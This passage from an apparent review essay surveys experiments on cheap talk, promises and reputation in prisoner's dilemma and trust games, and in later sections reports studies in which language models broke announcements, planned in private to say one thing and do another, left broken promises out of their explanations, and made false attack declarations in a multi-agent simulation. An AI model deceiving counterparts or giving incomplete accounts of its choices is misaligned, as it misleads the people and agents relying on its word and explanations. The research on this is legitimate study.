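|---|---|---|---|
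| 3 | First round | 39% | 28% |
| 3 | All rounds | 25% | 21% |
| 4 | First round | 47% | 60% |
| 4 | All rounds | 33% | 44% |

The increases in cooperation with a benefit of 4 are statistically significant, but the evidence for a decrease with a benefit of 3 is weaker. The decrease in the first round is borderline (*p* = 0.063), and the decrease across all rounds could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.313), although the paper's abstract says that communication reduced overall cooperation. At the least, messages did not increase cooperation in the game where showing intentions had nearly doubled it at Harvard.

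Most messages were honest in both games.

| Share of all messages | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to cooperate and said so | 20% | 44% |
| Intended to defect and said so | 48% | 34% |
| Untrue | 32% | 22% |

Nearly all untrue messages came from players who chose to defect but claimed they had chosen to cooperate. Players who intended to defect admitted it about equally often in both games (60% and 61%). Honesty was higher with a benefit of 4 only because more players cooperated and so had no defection to lie about. Almost everyone lied at least once (98% of players with a benefit of 3 and 92% with a benefit of 4), but more than half lied in no more than 30% of their messages.

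### How mostly honest messages can fail

The overall honesty rate is a poor guide to whether to believe an excuse, because a partner needs the message mainly when a player defects and claims to have meant to cooperate. In every 1,000 moves of the game with a benefit of 3, players intend to cooperate in about 200, and 25 of those come out as defections with a true excuse. In about 320 others, players intend to defect and lie about it, and 280 of those come out as defections with a false excuse. Only 25 of the 305 excuses are therefore true, or 8%, which matches the figure Arechar and colleagues report. With a benefit of 4, 24% of excuses were true.

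The messages still carried some information. About one defection in 20 would be an accident at the cooperation rate that Arechar and colleagues observed with a benefit of 3 and no messages. An excuse made an accident somewhat more likely than that, though still improbable. An admission was much more informative, because players who had meant to cooperate almost never said they had meant to defect.

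Players took account of excuses, especially from partners with a good record. With a benefit of 4, if the partner had cooperated and said so two rounds ago, players forgave a defection 52% of the time when the partner made an excuse and 29% of the time when the partner admitted defecting. If the partner had made the same excuse two rounds running, players forgave only 16% of the time. With a benefit of 3, the figures were 31%, 14% and 7%.

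Liars could exploit this willingness to forgive. In the game with a benefit of 3, a player who always defected and blamed the computer would earn an average of 2.375 points per round if their partner believed every excuse, compared with 0.875 from mutual cooperation. An estimated 20% of players in that game always defected and always claimed to have cooperated. They earned 0.39 points per round, more than players using any other strategy that Arechar and colleagues identified. Another 41% always defected and admitted it, earning 0.26. Evidently, some people disliked lying enough to give up money, or never discovered that lying earned more.

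These lies explain why messages didn't help when the benefit was 3, but not why messages might reduce cooperation. Arechar and colleagues suggest that the messages made players more suspicious of each other. If so, the suspicion probably didn't come from being deceived repeatedly, because first-round cooperation did not fall significantly over the session.

Forgiving worked better with a benefit of 4. Players who usually opened by cooperating and saying so earned 0.95 points per round, compared with 0.85 for everyone else. An earlier draft by Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016), *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, separates true excuses from false ones. Players who always opened with honest cooperation earned 0.18 points per round less than most others when their partner opened by defecting with a false excuse, and 0.30 more when the excuse was true. These figures are imprecise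 because they come from only 33 and 20 of their games. The few players who always defected and lied about it earned 0.99 points per round with a benefit of 4, about as much as the cooperators.

### What verification adds

The Harvard and Nottingham experiments can be roughly compared because both included a game with a benefit of 3. At Harvard, showing players' true intentions raised cooperation from 32% to 60%. At Nottingham, cooperation was 21% when players could state their intentions and 25% when they could not send messages. The groups differed in other ways, and Nottingham players cooperated less than Harvard players even in identical games without disclosure, so the changes within each experiment are more informative than the levels.

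Players also relied much more on verified intentions than on messages. When the verified intention conflicted with the actual move, 82% of players' next moves matched the intention, whereas only 34% matched a message that conflicted with the actual move. The players in Nottingham were right to be more sceptical, since most excuses were false.

Verifying intentions matters most when the payoffs are too low to support cooperation under noise, because verification then creates a cooperative equilibrium that did not exist before. Messages cannot create one among selfish players, who will claim good intentions whatever they did, but they can still help players reach a cooperative equilibrium that already exists. Neither study tested verified intentions with a benefit of 4, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain messages achieved at that benefit level.

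Richer conversation can partly make up for the lack of verification. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, let players chat freely in a noisy prisoner's dilemma. Chatting before the game produced very high initial cooperation, which was enough to keep cooperation high when players could see their partner's actual choices. When they saw only noisy signals of those choices, they had to keep talking during the game to sustain it. In the 2018 version, they report that players who could communicate were slower to punish, and that many truthfully shared the signals they had received.

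Xu and Zheng (2023), in *Communication in Repeated Games Under Private Monitoring*, also found that most messages about private observations were true, and that players responded to them as they did to public signals. People may find it easier to be honest about what they saw their partner do than about their own defections.

More accurate information does not always increase cooperation, because it can also stop players from excusing an apparent defection as an error. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, had students in Konstanz play a repeated dilemma in which each player's move produced a public signal that was wrong 20% of the time. In one version, the errors were independent. In the other, the two signals always matched if both players had made the same choice, so a cooperator who saw different signals knew that the partner had defected.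 In theory, selfish players could sustain cooperation only in the second version.

Cooperation was nearly identical, at 78% with matching signals and 79% with independent ones. Players who had cooperated responded differently, however, when the signals showed them cooperating and their partner defecting. With independent signals, the partner might have been unlucky, and these players cooperated again 79% of the time. With matching signals, the partner had certainly defected, and they cooperated again only 33% of the time. An estimated 40% of players with matching signals stopped cooperating for good once the signals differed. All players could chat for two minutes before each game, which may explain why cooperation was so high even with independent signals and left little room for better information to raise it. With matching signals, a cooperator could also be certain that the partner had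 chosen to defect, but never that the partner had chosen to cooperate, whereas the Harvard players could see either choice.

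## Promises and why they are kept or broken

In Charness's prisoner's dilemma experiment in Barcelona, students who announced that they would cooperate did so only about one time in ten. In other experiments, most people kept their word to a stranger even though breaking it paid more and the stranger would never have known. This may be partly because the people in those other experiments had made promises rather than just announcing a plan. Economists disagree about why people keep promises, and the reason affects whether anyone should rely on a promise from a language model.

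### A trust game with one-way messages

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had students in Santa Barbara play a trust game once for real money. The first player chooses Out or In. Out ends the game with $5 for each player. If the first player chooses In, the second player decides whether to roll a die. If they don't roll, they get $14 and the first player gets nothing. If they roll, they get $10, and the first player gets $12 unless the die comes up 1, which leaves the first player with nothing.

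A roll is worth $10 on average to the first player, so one who cares only about money should choose In if the chance of a roll is above 1/2. The second player gives up $4 by rolling, so a promise to roll is not self-committing for a selfish player, who would take the $14 even if the first player believed the promise. Because of the die, the second player can also pass off a broken promise as bad luck.

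In some sessions, second players could write whatever they liked on a sheet of paper, which the first players read before choosing. In other sessions, only the first players could write, or nobody could. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which Out paid $7 each, so a first player needed 70% confidence to choose In. Second players chose without knowing whether their partner had chosen In, so the figures for rolling include all second players.

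| Payoff from Out | Who could write | First player chose In | Second player rolled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Nobody | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 | Second player | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5 | First player | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 | Nobody | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | Second player | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Messages from second players, who would face the temptation, raised both trust and trustworthiness in both versions, while those from first players made no significant difference.

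Charness and Dufwenberg then sorted the second players' messages by whether they contained a promise, counting any statement of intent as a promise. These are the combined results from both versions.

| | Promise (48 pairs) | No promise (43 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose In | 79% | 37% |
| Second player rolled | 79% | 33% |
| Both | 62% | 14% |

First players were right to believe promises. After a promise, choosing In was worth an average of $7.50 when Out paid $5, and $8.30 when Out paid $7.

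The gap between 79% and 33% probably overstates the effect of promising, because people who already meant to roll may have been more willing to promise. But the overall share of second players who rolled also rose, from 34% when nobody could write to 57% when second players could. Differences in who chose to promise could not have caused that rise, so the chance to write must have changed what some second players did.

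### Guilt, or a preference for keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain these results by guilt aversion, the idea that people feel guilty when they give others less than those others expected. Let τ be the second player's estimate of how likely the first player thinks a roll is. The second player then believes that the first player expects to receive 10τ dollars. Not rolling leaves the first player with nothing, so the disappointment is also 10τ dollars, and the value of not rolling to the second player is

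14 − 10γτ,

where γ is the amount of guilt the second player feels per dollar of disappointment. Rolling is worth 10, so the second player rolls if γτ is greater than 0.4.

A second player with γ = 0.5 rolls only if τ is above 0.8. If this player thinks a promise has raised the first player's confidence from 60% to 90%, the value of not rolling falls from 11 to 9.5, and rolling becomes the better choice. A first player who foresees this has good reason to be confident, so the promise can be partly self-fulfilling. A second player with γ below 0.4 never rolls, whatever the first player expects.

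The alternative explanation is that people dislike breaking their word. Not rolling after a promise is then worth 14 − *c* to the second player, where *c* measures their dislike of breaking the promise. The second player rolls if *c* is greater than 4, whatever the first player expects.

A third idea, that people repay kindness, does not easily explain the results. Charness and Dufwenberg point out that a first player who chooses In after a promise expects to get $10, so the choice looks less generous than choosing In without a promise. A second player who only wanted to repay kindness would therefore have less reason to roll after promising to do so.

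To test for guilt, Charness and Dufwenberg asked the second players what they thought the first players had expected, and paid for accurate guesses. In all five treatments, second players who rolled gave significantly higher guesses than those who didn't. When Out paid $5 and second players could write, the average guess was 73% among those who rolled and 45% among those who didn't. Among second players with similar guesses, those who could write were no more likely to roll than those whose partner could write. Charness and Dufwenberg took this as evidence against a fixed cost of lying, since only the second players who could write had the chance to lie.

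The weakness of this evidence is that people's choices may shape their guesses. A person who intends to roll may assume that others expect this, and will then report high expectations even if guilt did not influence the choice. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to vary promises and expectations independently.

### Switching partners after the promise

In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) did this by giving some players a new partner after they had talked. In each of eight rounds, students in Jena formed new pairs and exchanged short messages, and most promised to roll. The computer then made one member of each pair the dictator, who alone decided what both would earn. The dictator had the same options as Charness and Dufwenberg's second player, in euros instead of dollars.

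Before the decision, the computer gave half of the dictators a new partner from another pair. These dictators knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier conversation, but recipients did not know whether there had been a switch. A recipient who had received a promise therefore had the same reason to expect a roll either way, and the dictator knew this. Guilt about disappointing expectations should make dictators roll just as often for a new partner who had received somebody else's promise as for their original partner, whereas a preference for keeping their own word should make them roll more often for the original partner.

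Dictators who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time for their original partner, but only 54% of the time for a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. Their estimates of how much the partner expected a roll were similar in both cases (80% and 76%). When the new partner had received no promise, the estimate was only 62%, but dictators still rolled 52% of the time. In this experiment, people cared about their own promise to a particular person, and expectations alone made almost no difference.

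Dictators in Vanberg's experiment who hadn't promised anything rolled between 52% and 56% of the time, about the same as promise-makers who had changed partners. This shows that the promise-makers were not just kinder people.

### Changing expectations while the promise stands

Expectations could still matter when the dictator's own promise supports them. Experiments that switch partners cannot test this, because the dictator has made no promise to the new partner. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, therefore kept the partners together and varied what the recipient could expect after the promise.

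In their game, 280 students in Los Angeles took turns as senders and recipients. The sender could write to the recipient, who then chose whether to take part or to end the game with $2 each. If the recipient took part, a random device determined whether the sender could pay anything. The chance was 5/6 with a reliable device and 1/6 with an unreliable one. Both players knew which device they had, but only the sender knew whether payment was possible. A sender who could pay chose a performance level *a* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The sender then received 14 − 4*a* dollars and the recipient received 12*a* dollars.

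A sender who had the unreliable device but turned out to be able to pay faced a recipient who expected very little, though the promise was the same. Recipients found out at the end whether payment had been possible, so a sender who chose not to pay could not blame the device.

Senders who had promised to pay gave an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. Among senders who wrote something else or nothing, the differences were not statistically significant. Ederer and Stremitzer propose that guilt depends on having made a promise, and write the sender's satisfaction as

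14 − 4*a* − μ(γ/*k*)*D*<sup>*k*</sup>.

Here *D* is the number of dollars by which the payment falls short of what the sender thinks the recipient expects, or zero if it doesn't fall short. μ is 1 if the sender made a promise and 0 otherwise, γ is again the sensitivity to guilt, and *k* determines how steeply guilt rises as the shortfall grows. They fitted a version of this formula, with a term for altruism added, to the choices of 104 senders. Just over half showed some guilt, and about a quarter showed enough to fully meet the recipient's expectations.

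Expectations therefore affect payments only slightly when the promise stays the same. Senders who had promised thought that recipients expected $7.18 with the reliable device and $1.28 with the unreliable one, a drop of $5.90, but they paid only 60 cents less. A sender who only wanted to avoid disappointing the recipient would have paid about $1.28 with the unreliable device. Senders paid $6.48, so they must have had another motive for most of it, such as altruism or a wish to keep the promise.

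The claim that expectations matter only after a promise is also tentative. The effect of the device was significantly larger after a promise than after no message (*p* = 0.04), but not significantly larger than after a message without a promise (*p* = 0.12). And because each sender chose an amount for both devices, some may have felt they ought to choose different amounts.

### The original game with switched partners

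A 2019 experiment in Rome combined the original trust game with Vanberg's partner-switching. Only the second player could write messages, and the first player chose In or Out before any switch. The table compares people in Jena and Rome who had promised to roll.

| Promise-makers | Original partner | New partner who had received a promise | New partner who had received none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jena: rolled | 73% | 54% | 52% |
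| Jena: thought the partner expected a roll | 80% | 76% | 62% |
| Rome: rolled | 74% | 70% | 59% |
| Rome: thought the partner expected a roll | 70% | 67% | 54% |

In Rome, promise-makers rolled about as often for a new partner who had received somebody else's promise as for their original partner. They rolled significantly less often for a new partner who had received no promise and who they thought expected less. Both results are the opposite of Vanberg's and support the guilt explanation. They also conflict with Ederer and Stremitzer's formula, under which a person's expectations should not matter if the player has promised them nothing.

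The form of the conversation may explain the difference. In Jena, both students could write and either might become the dictator, so they could agree that whoever became dictator would roll. Breaking a mutual agreement may feel worse than breaking a one-way promise. The difference may also arise because first players in Rome had taken a risk by choosing In, sometimes because of a promise, whereas recipients in Jena had nothing to decide. The experiments differed in both ways, so comparing them doesn't show which mattered.

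Neither explanation is enough by itself. Vanberg's results are hard to explain unless people prefer to honour their own agreements, and the results from Los Angeles and Rome are hard to explain unless expectations also affect behaviour.

### When a promise has little effect

A promise can have much less effect when the speaker doesn't choose the words. In 2010, Charness and Dufwenberg let second players send a ready-made promise instead of a message of their own, and Ederer and Stremitzer report that such promises had only small effects. A personal message may show effort or create a sense of contact that a standard sentence does not.

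Whether a promise is kept also seems to depend on whether somebody receives it. According to Ederer and Stremitzer, Ismayilov and Potters found that second players were more trustworthy if the experimenters delivered their message. If people only wanted to act consistently with what they had written, delivery should not matter. But delivery also increased trustworthiness among people who had promised nothing, so contact with the partner may matter more than the promise. Ismayilov and Potters argue that cooperative people are more likely to make promises, and that promises don't make people trustworthy.

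The partner-switching experiments give this argument mixed support. In Jena, promise-makers were no more generous than others once they had a new partner. In Rome, they rolled 59% of the time even for a new partner who had received no promise, while people who had not promised rolled only 29% of the time for their original partner. One possible reason is that 79% of messages in Jena contained a promise, compared with 47% in Rome, and a promise is weaker evidence about the person who makes it when nearly everyone promises.

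Delay seems to weaken the effect of communication less than one might expect. Ederer and Schneider found that the effect persisted when three weeks passed before the second player had to choose.

### Language models and assigned promises

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, stick to public announcements in one-shot games. Each prompt explained the game, told the model what it and the other players had announced, and asked for its actual choice. The models did not write the announcements themselves.

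In three of the six games, players chose between two options. These games involved splitting a restaurant bill, volunteering for a task that lowers the volunteer's payoff, and going to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half of the players turn up. In the other three, players chose a number from 0 to 5. These involved contributing to a public good, catching fish from a lake that collapses if the players take too many, and putting effort into a project whose reward depends on whoever does the least. Shi and colleagues examined all the distinct combinations of announcements for groups of three, four and five.

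On average, the models did not do what they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues divide these deviations into four classes by what would happen if everyone else kept to their announcements.

| Class of deviation | Effect on the model's payoff | Effect on the group | How often models deviated this way when they could |
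|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No higher | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No higher | No better | 19.3% |

Many of these deviations do not resemble betrayal. In one scenario, three players fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The model has announced a catch of two, and the others have announced four each. If everyone keeps their word, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. A model that catches one fish instead of two saves the lake, which counts as a win-win deviation. Shi and colleagues cover so many combinations that they include some announcements no sensible player would have made.

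A more useful comparison is with a model that ignores its own announcements. Such a model would deviate from them in 50% of scenarios in the three games with two options and 83.3% in the games with six, an average of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini also averaged 66.7%, and its rate in nearly every game matched the expected one, so its announcements seem to have had almost no influence on its choices. By contrast, Qwen3-30B contributed exactly what it had announced in every public goods scenario.

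The prompts gave the models good reason to ignore their announcements. The rules set the goal of maximising the final payout and attached no penalty to breaking an announcement, so a player's best choice depended on what the others did, not on what it had already said. Shi and colleagues also had no human comparison group. People might not feel bound by assigned promises either, since ready-made promises have little effect on them.

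Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanation that accompanied each of 20,428 deviations. About half of the explanations did not mention the announcement. Another 30% described the change neutrally, for example as an adjustment. Only 16% openly described a broken promise or discussed the strategy behind it. GPT-5-mini left out the announcement in 83% of its explanations, compared with only 19% for Qwen3-235B.

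Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models were maximising their payoff without reflecting on the promise, rather than trying to deceive. The models' explanations of their choices are weak evidence for this, because the prompts asked only for brief reasoning and a model can leave out something it took into account. The explanations also don't always match the choices. In one published example, Qwen3-30B's explanation supports keeping its promise to catch no fish, but its recorded choice is to catch five.

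### Promises that models write themselves

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues found that models often broke even announcements they had written themselves. The models played in groups of five copies of the same model over ten rounds, and how often they broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in the effort game but 61.9% in the volunteering game. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% in the effort game and 96.7% in the restaurant game. Llama-4-Maverick broke 10.2% in the fishing game and 98.6% in the bar game.

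Writing the announcement is therefore not enough to make a model stick to it. The low rates of broken promises also don't necessarily reflect a preference for keeping promises. In the effort game, a player who expects the others to do what they announced usually earns the most by matching the lowest effort among them, so players who have agreed on a level have a selfish reason to keep to it.

The models' private plans suggest that they also broke their announcements knowingly. In the games where they broke the most announcements, they had already planned to say one thing and do another in more than 90% of cases. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where it had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, by contrast, models rarely mentioned a broken promise when explaining their choices. But the planning prompt asked each model both what it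 would do and what it would say in public, which made it consider both and may have suggested that the answers could differ. A model that doesn't mention a promise when explaining its choice may still be able to recognise that it is breaking one.

The first round best shows whether the models have any general reluctance to break their word, because they have not yet seen any results. In the restaurant game, Claude agents broke all of their announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second. In the public goods game, both Claude and GPT agents broke nearly all of theirs in the first round but fewer than one in ten by the end. In the volunteering game, GPT agents broke 10% in the first round and over 30% by the fifth. The models seem to have adjusted to which choices were rewarded, or to what the others did, rather than starting with a reluctance to break their word.

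Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, studied declarations in a longer and more complicated game. Twenty agents, all running GPT-5-mini, built industry and military forces while using up a shared natural environment. Each turn, an agent could tell its neighbours whom, if anyone, it would attack in the next turn. 44% of declarations were false when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65% were false when the prompt stated that lying was allowed.

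Few of these false declarations were broken promises. Agents usually threatened an attack and didn't carry it out, or named one target and attacked another. Declarations of peace followed by an attack made up only 0.4% to 2% of all declarations, although they must be a larger share of the declarations of peace. Some of the other false declarations may have been sincere, because agents saw their neighbours' current forces before acting and could have found that a target they had threatened was too strong.

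The declarations affected the outcome even though so many were false. The environment ended up exhausted in 40% of simulations without declarations and 7% of those with them. But with declarations, the average share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%, and attacks rose slightly. When agents could also see how truthful their neighbours had been, they lied about as often overall but broke declarations of peace less often, and no simulations ended in collapse.

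### Which human motive could carry over

A model would need to estimate what its counterpart expects, and try to avoid disappointing those expectations, for guilt to make it keep its promises. A preference for keeping its word would require less, because the model would only have to give weight to what it has said. Developers could train this preference without giving the model anything like human feelings, and could test the result by changing only the announcement.

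*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* in effect includes this test, and the results are discouraging. GPT-5-mini's announcements made almost no difference. Qwen3-30B always followed its announcements in the public goods game, but departed from them in at least three-quarters of the scenarios in the bar game. Its perfect record in the public goods game may not reflect a preference for keeping promises, since a model that repeats a number from its prompt would do the same.

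None of these studies tests whether models have an equivalent of guilt, because none changes what the counterpart expects while keeping the model's announcement the same. Ederer and Stremitzer's random device would make this possible. An experimenter could have a model make a promise, tell both sides that the model will probably be unable to keep it, and see whether the model pays less when it turns out to be able to keep it.

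A model's instructions could also override either motive. No one instructed the students in Santa Barbara to earn as much as possible, so they could follow their own consciences. The models in both of Shi and colleagues' studies did receive that instruction. An operator can also change a model's instructions after it makes a promise, so the model may have different goals by the time it has to keep the promise.

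Even an agent that cares a lot about keeping its word may promise something it cannot do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes this problem from breaking a promise that the agent could have kept. For example, an agent with no memory between sessions might promise to follow up next week, and that promise is defective from the moment it is made. A counterpart would therefore need to know both what the agent can do and whether it tends to keep its word. If the agent's actions follow from a program that the counterpart can read, the counterpart can learn both from the program, which can also make the commitment binding.

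## Revealing what kind of player one faces

A promise covers only one decision. A player's type is the lasting disposition behind many such decisions, so a counterpart who knew it could predict them and might not need a promise. If types were known, conditional cooperators could find one another and refuse to cooperate with selfish players. Whether this sorting raises cooperation depends on how common conditional cooperators are.

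### Sorting in two populations

In the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a conditional cooperator with a felt loss of 4 cooperates if the other player's chance of cooperating is at least 1/3. If 60% of players are of this type and the rest are selfish, conditional cooperators who expect each other to cooperate will do so even when nobody can tell the types apart, but if only 20% are, they will defect.

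When types are visible, conditional cooperators cooperate only with each other. The table shows how often players cooperate in each population and how many points they earn on average. It includes a case where players can also choose their partners, so conditional cooperators always play each other.

| Conditional cooperators | Types | Cooperative choices | Conditional cooperators earn | Selfish players earn | Average |
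|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Hidden | 60% | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.44 |
| 60% | Visible, random partners | 36% | 2.2 | 1 | 1.72 |
| 60% | Visible, chosen partners | 60% | 3 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 20% | Hidden | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 20% | Visible, random partners | 4% | 1.4 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 20% | Visible, chosen partners | 20% | 3 | 1 | 1.40 |

Sorting protects conditional cooperators in both populations, but it raises cooperation only where they would otherwise be too pessimistic to cooperate. In the 60% population, the average payoff falls even when players can choose their partners, because two cooperator-defector pairs earn 10 points in total, while one pair of cooperators and one pair of defectors earn 8. The totals would be equal if a defector matched with a cooperator earned 4 instead of 5.

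Recognition also has to be mutual and fairly accurate. Suppose that in the population with 20% conditional cooperators, each player judges the other's type correctly three times out of four. Of the partners who seem cooperative, 43% really are. But those partners will cooperate only if they have also judged the player correctly, which happens 75% of the time. The chance that a partner who seems cooperative will cooperate is therefore 32%, just short of the threshold, so even conditional cooperators who seem cooperative to each other defect.

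### Recognising a cooperator in conversation

Balliet's meta-analysis found that free conversation has a large effect on cooperation. This may be partly because talking helps people judge how cooperative their partner is. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) tries to measure how much of the effect comes from this, and considers two other explanations. Talking may reduce social distance, because it is harder to cheat somebody who isn't anonymous, or it may let people make promises that they then dislike breaking.

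Students in Amsterdam played a prisoner's dilemma once. Each earned €8 if both cooperated and €4 if both defected, while a lone defector earned €12 and a lone cooperator nothing. The four treatments differed in what happened before the choice:

- **Baseline:** Players chose first and then met their partner for ten seconds in silence.
- **Silent:** The same ten-second meeting came before the choice.
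- **Restricted:** Players talked face to face for two minutes, but could not say anything that one of the two choices would turn into a lie. "I will cooperate" was therefore against the rules.
- **Unrestricted:** Players talked for two minutes about whatever they liked.

Baseline players also knew they would meet their partner, so a wish to avoid an awkward encounter cannot explain any difference between Baseline and Silent. Players estimated the chance that their partner would cooperate, once before the meeting and once after both the meeting and the choice. The last column shows how much higher the later estimates were for partners who cooperated than for partners who defected.

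| Treatment | Cooperated | Both cooperated | Average later estimate | Accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21% | 4% | 34% | 6 |
| Silent | 24% | 8% | 37% | 2 |
| Restricted | 43% | 22% | 55% | 16 |
| Unrestricted | 77% | 68% | 70% | 37 |

Seeing the partner made no detectable difference, so social distance does not seem to matter here. Talking without promises raised cooperation by 19 percentage points over Silent, and allowing promises added another 34. Free conversation raised cooperation by 56 points over Baseline.

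He and colleagues divided up those 56 points by looking at how often players cooperated at each level of confidence in their partner. In the three treatments without promises, more confident players cooperated more, and the relationship was almost the same in all three. He and colleagues used this relationship to predict how often the Unrestricted players would have cooperated if promises had changed only their confidence. The prediction was 62.4%, 14.6 points below the actual rate. They attribute those 14.6 points, about 26% of the total effect, to the commitment that promises create, and the other 74% to "type recognition".

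The label "recognition" is too generous, because the 74% includes everything that worked by changing what players expected, and much of that change depended on promises. If a promise makes a player more likely to cooperate and the partner foresees this, the partner's extra confidence counts as recognition, although the partner has learned nothing about the player's lasting disposition. The estimates are also open to doubt, because players gave the later ones after choosing and earned nothing for accuracy. Some defectors may have reported low expectations to justify what they had done, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

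A separate test suggests that players recognised plans better than dispositions. After the game, each player made 24 choices between ways of dividing money with someone else, which He and colleagues used to classify the player as selfish or social. Players were no more confident in social partners than in selfish ones. In Baseline, social players were 41 percentage points more likely to cooperate than selfish players with otherwise similar characteristics, but they were only 14 points more likely in Unrestricted, where people had talked first. Selfish players who promised to cooperate kept their word 84% of the time. Conversation apparently got many selfish players to cooperate, rather than exposing them so that others could avoid them.

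Promises were still useful evidence about the choice at hand. Of the 74 Unrestricted players, 61 made a promise and 54 of those cooperated, compared with 3 of the 13 who made no promise.

Appearance alone is a much poorer guide. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Myagkov and Orbell seated students in full view of each other, did not let them talk, and had them take turns choosing partners. The students had already played five games with unknown partners, which showed how cooperative each student was. Those who had never cooperated were picked in the first half of the order 56% of the time in one set of sessions and 62% in another, compared with 19% and 21% for those who had cooperated more than twice. Only 27 students were that cooperative, so the results are better evidence that people cannot spot cooperators by sight than that they are drawn to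 defectors.

### A past action or a message

A record of what a player has done is harder to fake than an impression. Bracht and Feltovich (2009), in *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, compared such a record with a message in a trust game played by 240 people, mostly students in London and Exeter. An investor could either keep 2 points, leaving the other player, the allocator, with nothing, or invest them. The allocator could then split the proceeds, giving each player 4 points, or keep all 8. Investing was therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a split was above 1/2.

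After five rounds of practice, everyone played ten more rounds, each with a different partner. In some sessions the allocator first sent a message, usually just "Split" or "Keep". In others the investor saw what the allocator had done the last time an investor trusted them. Some sessions had both and some had neither. The earnings in the table follow from the number of times players made each choice.

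| What the investor saw | Invested | Allocator split, if trusted | Investor earned | Allocator earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 41% | 1.85 | 2.55 |
| Message | 41% | 40% | 1.84 | 2.59 |
| Past action | 63% | 82% | 2.82 | 2.98 |
| Both | 71% | 88% | 3.08 | 3.20 |

Messages alone had no effect. Charness and Dufwenberg's second players, who could write whatever they liked, had much more success, which fits other evidence that ready-made messages do little. Revealing a single past action, by contrast, doubled the share of trusted allocators who split. Both sides earned more, because allocators gained more from the extra investment than they gave up by splitting.

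Investors did use the record to sort allocators. They invested 83% of the time after seeing a split and 18% after seeing the allocator keep everything. But sorting can't be the main reason for the improvement. In the tenth round, when no later investor would see the allocator's choice, splitting fell to about the level in sessions without records. If records had only exposed allocators' lasting types, allocators would have kept splitting as often as before. Most of the gain must have come from selfish allocators who split in order to be trusted again.

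Standard theory predicts that selfish allocators wouldn't bother to build a good record, because everyone knew which round was the last. Bracht and Feltovich suggest that few people reason backwards from the last round through so many steps. Alternatively, if investors believe that a few allocators like to split, selfish allocators can profit by imitating them until near the end. In either case, a good record is weak evidence of how someone will act when nobody will find out, because selfish players also have a reason to build one.

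### Letting players withhold their record

Allocators in Bracht and Feltovich's experiment could not hide what they had done. Outside the laboratory people often can, for example by opening a new account on a trading site. In theory this should make little difference. Players with excellent records will show them, so others will judge anyone who shows nothing by the average of the remaining records. Players who are better than that average will then show theirs too. This repeats until only the players with the worst records hide them, and everyone knows that hiding means a bad record. Economists call this process unravelling. In many experiments it stops early because people are not suspicious enough of those who show nothing.

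*Does voluntary information disclosure lead to less cooperation than mandatory disclosure?* (Kirchsteiger, Lenaerts and Suchon, 2022) tested this with 386 people in Brussels and Lille. In each of 30 rounds, a first player could decline to play, which gave both players 5 points. If the first player entered, they chose to cooperate or defect, and the second player then responded by cooperating or defecting. Each player earned 10 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 20 and the cooperator earned 1. Cooperating was therefore better than declining only if the first player thought the second was at least 44% likely to cooperate in return.

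Second players always stated in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to defection. Their record showed the share of past rounds in which they chose to cooperate in each case, so it did not depend on how earlier partners had treated them. In two treatments, the record failed to arrive 10% of the time.

| Second player's record | First player cooperated | Second player would return cooperation | Both cooperated |
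|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 29% | 36% | 11% |
| Always shown | 42% | 53% | 26% |
| Shown if second player agrees | 37% | 53% | 24% |
| Always sent, 10% lost | 33% | 37% | 16% |
| Sent if second player agrees, 10% lost | 33% | 47% | 21% |

Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure. Kirchsteiger and colleagues describe the two as exactly as effective, but their estimate has a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points, so a modest difference is possible. Second players showed their records in about 60% of cases, and more often when the record was better. First players were suspicious when they saw no record. With voluntary disclosure, they cooperated 46% of the time when they saw a record and 19% when they didn't. When disclosure was mandatory and a record was missing by chance, cooperation fell less, from 37% to 27%. First players were already suspicious in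 the early rounds, so they didn't need to learn suspicion from being cheated.

Losing a tenth of the records reduced mutual cooperation by about 6 points, a surprisingly large drop. Kirchsteiger and colleagues suggest that people give too much weight to small probabilities. When disclosure was voluntary, second players with bad records could also withhold them and blame the loss, as players in Nottingham blamed the computer for their defections. But this does not seem to explain the drop, because cooperation fell at least as much when disclosure was mandatory and that excuse was unavailable.

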